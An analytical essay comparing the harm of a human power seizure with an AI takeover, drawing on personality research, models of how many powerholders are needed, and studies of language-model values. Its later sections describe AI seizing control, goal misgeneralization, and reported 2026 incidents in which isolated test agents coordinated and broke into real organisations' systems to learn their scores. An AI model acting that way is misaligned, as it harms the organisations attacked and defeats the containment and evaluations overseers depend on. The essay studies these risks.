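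Multiplication makes sense for some combinations, since a happy life without any freedom may be worth much less than its happiness alone would make it. It is less convincing for mistakes about who matters. The happy childhood of a farmer's daughter does not lose nine tenths of its value because the hens outside are miserable. Adding up the good and bad in every life seems more natural, and the damage then depends mainly on how many beings the ruler has overlooked and how badly they live.

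A Forethought essay reports that a surprising number of early readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and bringing most of it about. The essay argues against this view, partly because people may not want to follow moral conclusions that seem alien to them. MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5 to 10% of its potential, up from below 1% in his 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*.

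One reply is that a flourishing humanity would be wonderful, whatever fraction of the maximum it is. Moorhouse partly agrees, and warns in *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a score of 0.00001 can make a future sound barren when it may be far better than the world today. The gambles also lead to conclusions many people would reject. If the common-sense utopia scores below 0.5, a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of that utopia. Someone who refuses this gamble on behalf of everyone alive is not obviously making a mistake.

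The reply works well against the complaint that the ruler has left galaxies empty. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people will see no loss, and even someone who sees one can regard it as a missed opportunity. The reply works much less well if the prosperity depends on beings who suffer, because their suffering is a harm to them, not just a missing benefit.

Suppose the ruler's realm has 100 billion happy people, each with a life worth 1 unit, and 10 trillion digital workers. If the workers feel nothing, the total is 100 billion units. If they can feel and each has a slightly bad life, worth −0.05, they subtract 500 billion and the total is −400 billion, even though the people are just as happy. If there is a 20% chance that the workers can feel, the expected total is zero.

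## Would those who seize power care less widely than average, and would an AI do better?

The ruler discussed so far has average values, but people who seize power are not a random sample. Someone who seizes power has to want it enough to push others aside, so he may care less about other people than most people do. Having power may then change him further.

### Who reaches the top?

Psychologists call narcissism (self-importance and a craving for admiration), Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends) and psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt) the dark triad. Some add sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao showed extreme levels of such traits, and that a similar person with advanced AI might rule permanently.

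A psychopath gives other people's welfare a weight *w* near zero, and a sadist gives it a negative weight. A Machiavellian may hurt people only to get ahead, and Davidson points out that a ruler who already has everything has less reason to do so. Dark traits are also associated with hostility to particular groups. Althaus and Baumann cite studies linking these traits to nationalism and a preference for hierarchy, and psychopathic traits to opposition to animal rights.

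In *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, Nai and Toros (2020) had more than 1,800 scholars rate the personalities of 157 candidates in elections around the world. The 14 commonly described as autocrats, such as Putin, Erdoğan and Trump, scored higher on all three dark traits than the others, even when the comparison included only right-wing candidates. But about six experts rated each candidate, and they already knew how he had behaved, so a scholar who thinks of a leader as a strongman will probably call him callous too. Most of the field has this problem. A scoping review by Smith, Hachen and colleagues (2025) found that 80% of 40 studies of dark traits in politicians relied wholly or partly on outside raters.

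Researchers know more about ordinary leaders than about people who seize power. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Crede (2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders, with a correlation of about 0.07. They conclude that worry about psychopathic bosses may be overblown. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.16 between narcissism and becoming a leader, apparently because narcissists tend to be outgoing.

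However, even a weak correlation between a trait and the ability to win power can matter at the very top. If the correlation is *r* and both follow bell curves, someone *k* standard deviations above average in that ability will be, on average, *r* × *k* standard deviations above average in the trait. The most powerful person in the world might be six standard deviations above average in the ability to win power, or about one in a billion. With a correlation of 0.07, that person would typically be more psychopathic than 66% of people, and with 0.16, more narcissistic than 83%. If seizing power by force had a correlation of 0.3 with callousness, the ruler would typically be more callous than 96% of people.

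This calculation extrapolates from offices far beyond the data, and the relationship may not be a straight line. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, two of the researchers add that some boldness helps a leader but too much nastiness makes him less effective. Dictators have also needed lieutenants who trusted them. If AI did the fighting, a man too vicious to keep allies might succeed. But AI could also give power to someone who happened to run the right company at the right time, and such a person might be no worse than other executives.

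Dictators have varied. Althaus and Baumann mention Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who rose in fairly autocratic systems but did much less harm than Stalin or Mao. They also admit that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who caused disasters.

### Does power change people?

The psychologist Dacher Keltner argues that people often gain power by being considerate and become less considerate once they have it. In his best-known study, he and a colleague put students in groups of three, randomly made one the leader, and brought in a plate of cookies. The leaders were more likely to take an extra cookie and to eat with their mouths open. The researchers never published the study in a journal, and the behavior they observed is very different from tyranny.

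In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested whether power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. They asked 57 students to recall having power over someone or being in someone else's power, then to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. About 33% of those who had recalled having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backward to everyone else, compared with 12% of the others (*d* of roughly 0.7). But a project called Many Labs 3 repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people in 2016 and found almost no difference. The original result is no longer good evidence that power has this effect, though remembering power may be too weak a substitute for having it.

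Studies that give people real power over money are more convincing. In 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much they and their followers earned. The leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that shrank the group's total, and they did so more often when they had more followers or more options. Leaders who scored high on honesty behaved better only at first.

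Power affects people differently. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported in 2012 that feeling powerful made people take more from a shared pool if being moral was not an important part of how they saw themselves, and less if it was. Power may therefore widen the gap between good and bad rulers as well as make the average ruler worse.

### The animal protection law of 1933

Cruel rulers may still extend some moral concern beyond their own group. In April 1933 the Nazi government required butchers to stun animals before slaughter, which banned kosher slaughter. In November it passed a general animal protection law that made unnecessarily tormenting an animal punishable by up to two years in prison. The law banned force-feeding poultry and tearing the legs off live frogs, and required scientists to get permission for painful experiments. Hermann Göring had already threatened to send people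 who treated animals as lifeless property to concentration camps.

In 1942 the same government forbade Jews to keep pets. Victor Klemperer, a scholar in Dresden whom the regime classed as a Jew, wrote in his diary that he and his wife had to have their cat killed because they weren't allowed to give it away. That year, SS doctors at Dachau began immersing prisoners in icy water to study how they froze to death.

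The law is weak evidence of what Nazi leaders felt about animals. Animal protection was already popular in Germany, and its rule about slaughter was also a way to persecute Jews. But many supporters of the law probably did care about dogs and horses. Arnold Arluke and Boria Sax argued in 1992 that the Nazis ranked living things by supposed purity, with some animals above some people.

### Could secure power make a ruler kinder?

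The optimist in the 2026 online debate about obedient AI agrees that competing for power makes people worse, but thinks that secure power would make most of them better. Kings who lost their thrones often lost their lives, but a ruler with loyal superintelligent AI would have no one to fear, honest advice whenever he wanted it and perhaps centuries to think. If he began with slightly more goodwill than ill will, he could notice contradictions in his values, listen to critics safely and gradually become kinder. He would also probably rather be a hero than a villain if both were equally easy.

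This is partly plausible, because threat is one of the main things that turn indifference into hostility. The research on power is mixed. Aleksandra Cislak and colleagues found in 2018 that people with more power over their own lives tended to be less aggressive, while people with more power over others tended to be more aggressive. The ruler would have complete power of both kinds.

The optimist puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10% for the people most likely to control such an AI, but says he is very uncertain. A sadist who reflected for centuries might only become a more consistent sadist. A 10% chance of a very bad future outweighs a 90% chance of a good one if the bad future is more than nine times as bad as the good one is good. At 1%, it would have to be more than 99 times as bad.

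One critic replied that comfort makes people complacent. People often examine their lives because something feels wrong, and AI could provide endless distractions. The critic imagined giving the power to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and whose mind matures only if he asks for that too. The child would be unlikely to grow into the best version of himself.

Even with unlimited time, a lazy ruler might never ask his AI to help him reflect, because he might first ask for something that stops him from ever wanting to, such as a change to his own mind. Suppose that each day he has a chance *a* of starting to reflect and a chance *b* of making such a change. The chance that he reflects first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 1 in 10,000 and *b* is 3 in 10,000, that chance is only 25%, however long he lives.

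The optimist admits that leaders attract flatterers and tend to persist in bad decisions. A ruler who can't be overthrown may still want to be admired. He could earn admiration by treating people well, but he could also have his AI silence his critics or change what people think of him.

### Would more powerholders help?

*The Value of Moral Diversity* asks how many people would need to share power for one of them to care about the right things. The essay calls such people "bodhisattvas", after the Buddhist figures who work for the good of all beings. Bodhisattvas want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, while "rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. Most people are "easygoers", who want a pleasant life in this galaxy and don't much mind what happens in others. Easygoers will therefore trade away the distant galaxies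 for little in return, so bodhisattvas and rivals can split them.

Suppose bodhisattvas make up a fraction *p* of people, rivals make up a fraction *q*, and *N* people chosen at random hold equal power. The average share of the distant galaxies that goes to bodhisattvas is then

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*)

The second factor is the chance that the group contains at least one bodhisattva or rival. If each type makes up 1 in 10,000 people, the results are:

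| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva | Average share of distant galaxies for bodhisattvas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

A larger group of powerholders can also fund goods that everyone values a little, as with the shared tax to end poverty. If each person values a dollar spent on the shared good at *m* times a dollar spent on a private project, a tax on *N* people benefits them all when *N* ≥ 1/*m*. The essay's guess is that *m* lies between one millionth and 1, with each factor of ten equally likely. On that guess, 1,000 powerholders could fund half of all such goods, 10,000 could fund two thirds, and a million could fund them all.

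A larger group is also more likely to include a "destroyer", someone who might ruin everything if one person were able to. The essay guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people would do this. Together, these effects produce the essay's range of 10,000 to 1 million powerholders.

This range depends heavily on guesses. To estimate how common bodhisattvas are, the essay multiplies three numbers: 0.1 to 50% of people are committed enough to doing good, 10 to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100% of those start with the right intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. Real powerholders would also probably be more alike than the model's randomly chosen people. Ten thousand members of one party might share the same blind spots, and if they had seized power together, bodhisattvas would probably be rarer among them than in the general population.

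The model also gives more reason for hope about empty galaxies than about beings whom somebody already owns. A bodhisattva can cheaply buy what nobody else wants, but buying the freedom of digital workers would be expensive if an easygoer's comfort depends on them. A smaller group would still have one advantage over a single ruler, because its members could challenge each other. The essay suggests that most of that benefit comes from going from one powerholder to somewhere between 10 and 100.

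### Would an AI be a kinder ruler?

AI might also take power for itself. Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life sometimes still does. Developers can choose what they reward an AI for and monitor it far more closely than parents can monitor a child.

The comparison should be between a person who has seized power and an AI that has seized power, because an AI that takes over is unlikely to be typical. Suppose we score how good someone's values are, with higher scores being better, and humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that AI systems average 1, but with a standard deviation of 3 because we know much less about them. If only those scoring below −2 seize power, the humans who do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about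 −3.6. In this example, AI systems have better values than humans on average, but the ones that take over have worse values than the humans who do.

Davidson doubts this framing. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect rules and other people's rights, not on what they would do with the power. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, or willing to accept correction and shutdown, but they might still have made it care about people. A human who seized power, by contrast, would probably be self-obsessed and might want revenge. An AI seems less likely to be sadistic, since evolution did not shape it and no developer would deliberately train it to enjoy suffering.

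Because of these arguments, Davidson leans toward thinking that a human takeover would be worse. But he warns that developers increasingly train AI on tasks such as writing code, where an automatic score rewards success and not kindness. An AI that cared mainly about finishing tasks might fill the future with things that have almost no value to anyone.

### How widely do language models care?

Davidson's claim that current AI systems are kind rests mostly on how they behave in conversation. They are also often generous in tests. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT tended to be more altruistic and cooperative than most people in economic games. But a language model in a dictator game has no use for the money, so giving it away is no sacrifice.

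Language models' concern for animals resembles ours. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that the models usually recognized speciesist statements but seldom condemned them. The models scored slightly lower on speciesism than people did, yet they were more likely than people to save one human over several animals. When a human and an animal had equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference, although most adults in Caviola's earlier studies did. The models often wrote justifications for harming farmed animals but refused to write them for other animals. Developers seem to have passed on to the models both people's sympathy for animals and the exceptions people make to it.

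Results about foreigners depend more on how researchers ask. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had GPT-4o choose between many pairs of outcomes and inferred that it valued American lives less than Chinese ones, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. An American company made GPT-4o, so this is the opposite of national parochialism. But Ariba Khan and colleagues found that the model mostly called two options equally good when it was given that choice. Tiancheng Hu and colleagues had models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are". Nearly all the models without further training, and some of those trained to follow instructions, wrote more positively about "we" and more negatively about "they".

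AI systems' actions are better evidence than their written answers about hypothetical choices. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test would score the agents. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), Anadolu Agency reported similar break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests that the company had set up incorrectly.

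Neither incident suggests that the systems wanted to hurt anyone, and some of them may not have realized that their targets were real. This fits Davidson's view that an AI could break rules without being cruel. But the incidents weaken the claim that an AI that is kind in conversation will also be kind when it acts. An agent that breaks into a company's computers to learn about its own test score behaves as if the company's interests matter very little, and an AI that took over would probably be more like that agent than like a polite chatbot.

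### Values that leave out every human

A human ruler almost always cares about some people, even if only his family and friends, but an AI might care about none. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right. Training had rewarded it for reaching the coin, but it had learned a different goal that earned the same reward. A powerful AI could similarly learn to produce whatever earns approval in training without caring about the people who give it.

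If such an AI gave every human a weight of zero, it might cover farmland with computers because it had no reason to leave the land alone. It might not spare people for company either. In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues found that language models choosing between descriptions of products, papers or films tended to prefer those written by other language models. This may be partly because those descriptions were better, but it raises the possibility that AI systems will favor their own kind.

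One reader who replied to Davidson argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction, because almost no competent human wants everyone dead and most human desires, such as a ruler's desire for love or obedience, involve other people. Another reader answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with an AI he liked better. The first reader still thought extinction would be worse, since the survivors of a tyranny, or their descendants, might one day live under something better.

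Davidson thinks an AI trained on human writing is more likely to care about things people recognize, such as happiness or honesty, than about something completely alien. If he is right, it might even care about beings whom most humans neglect. An AI doesn't eat meat, so it would have less reason than a human ruler to keep factory farms. But it might have as much use for digital workers as a human ruler would, and being an AI would not guarantee that it cared about them.
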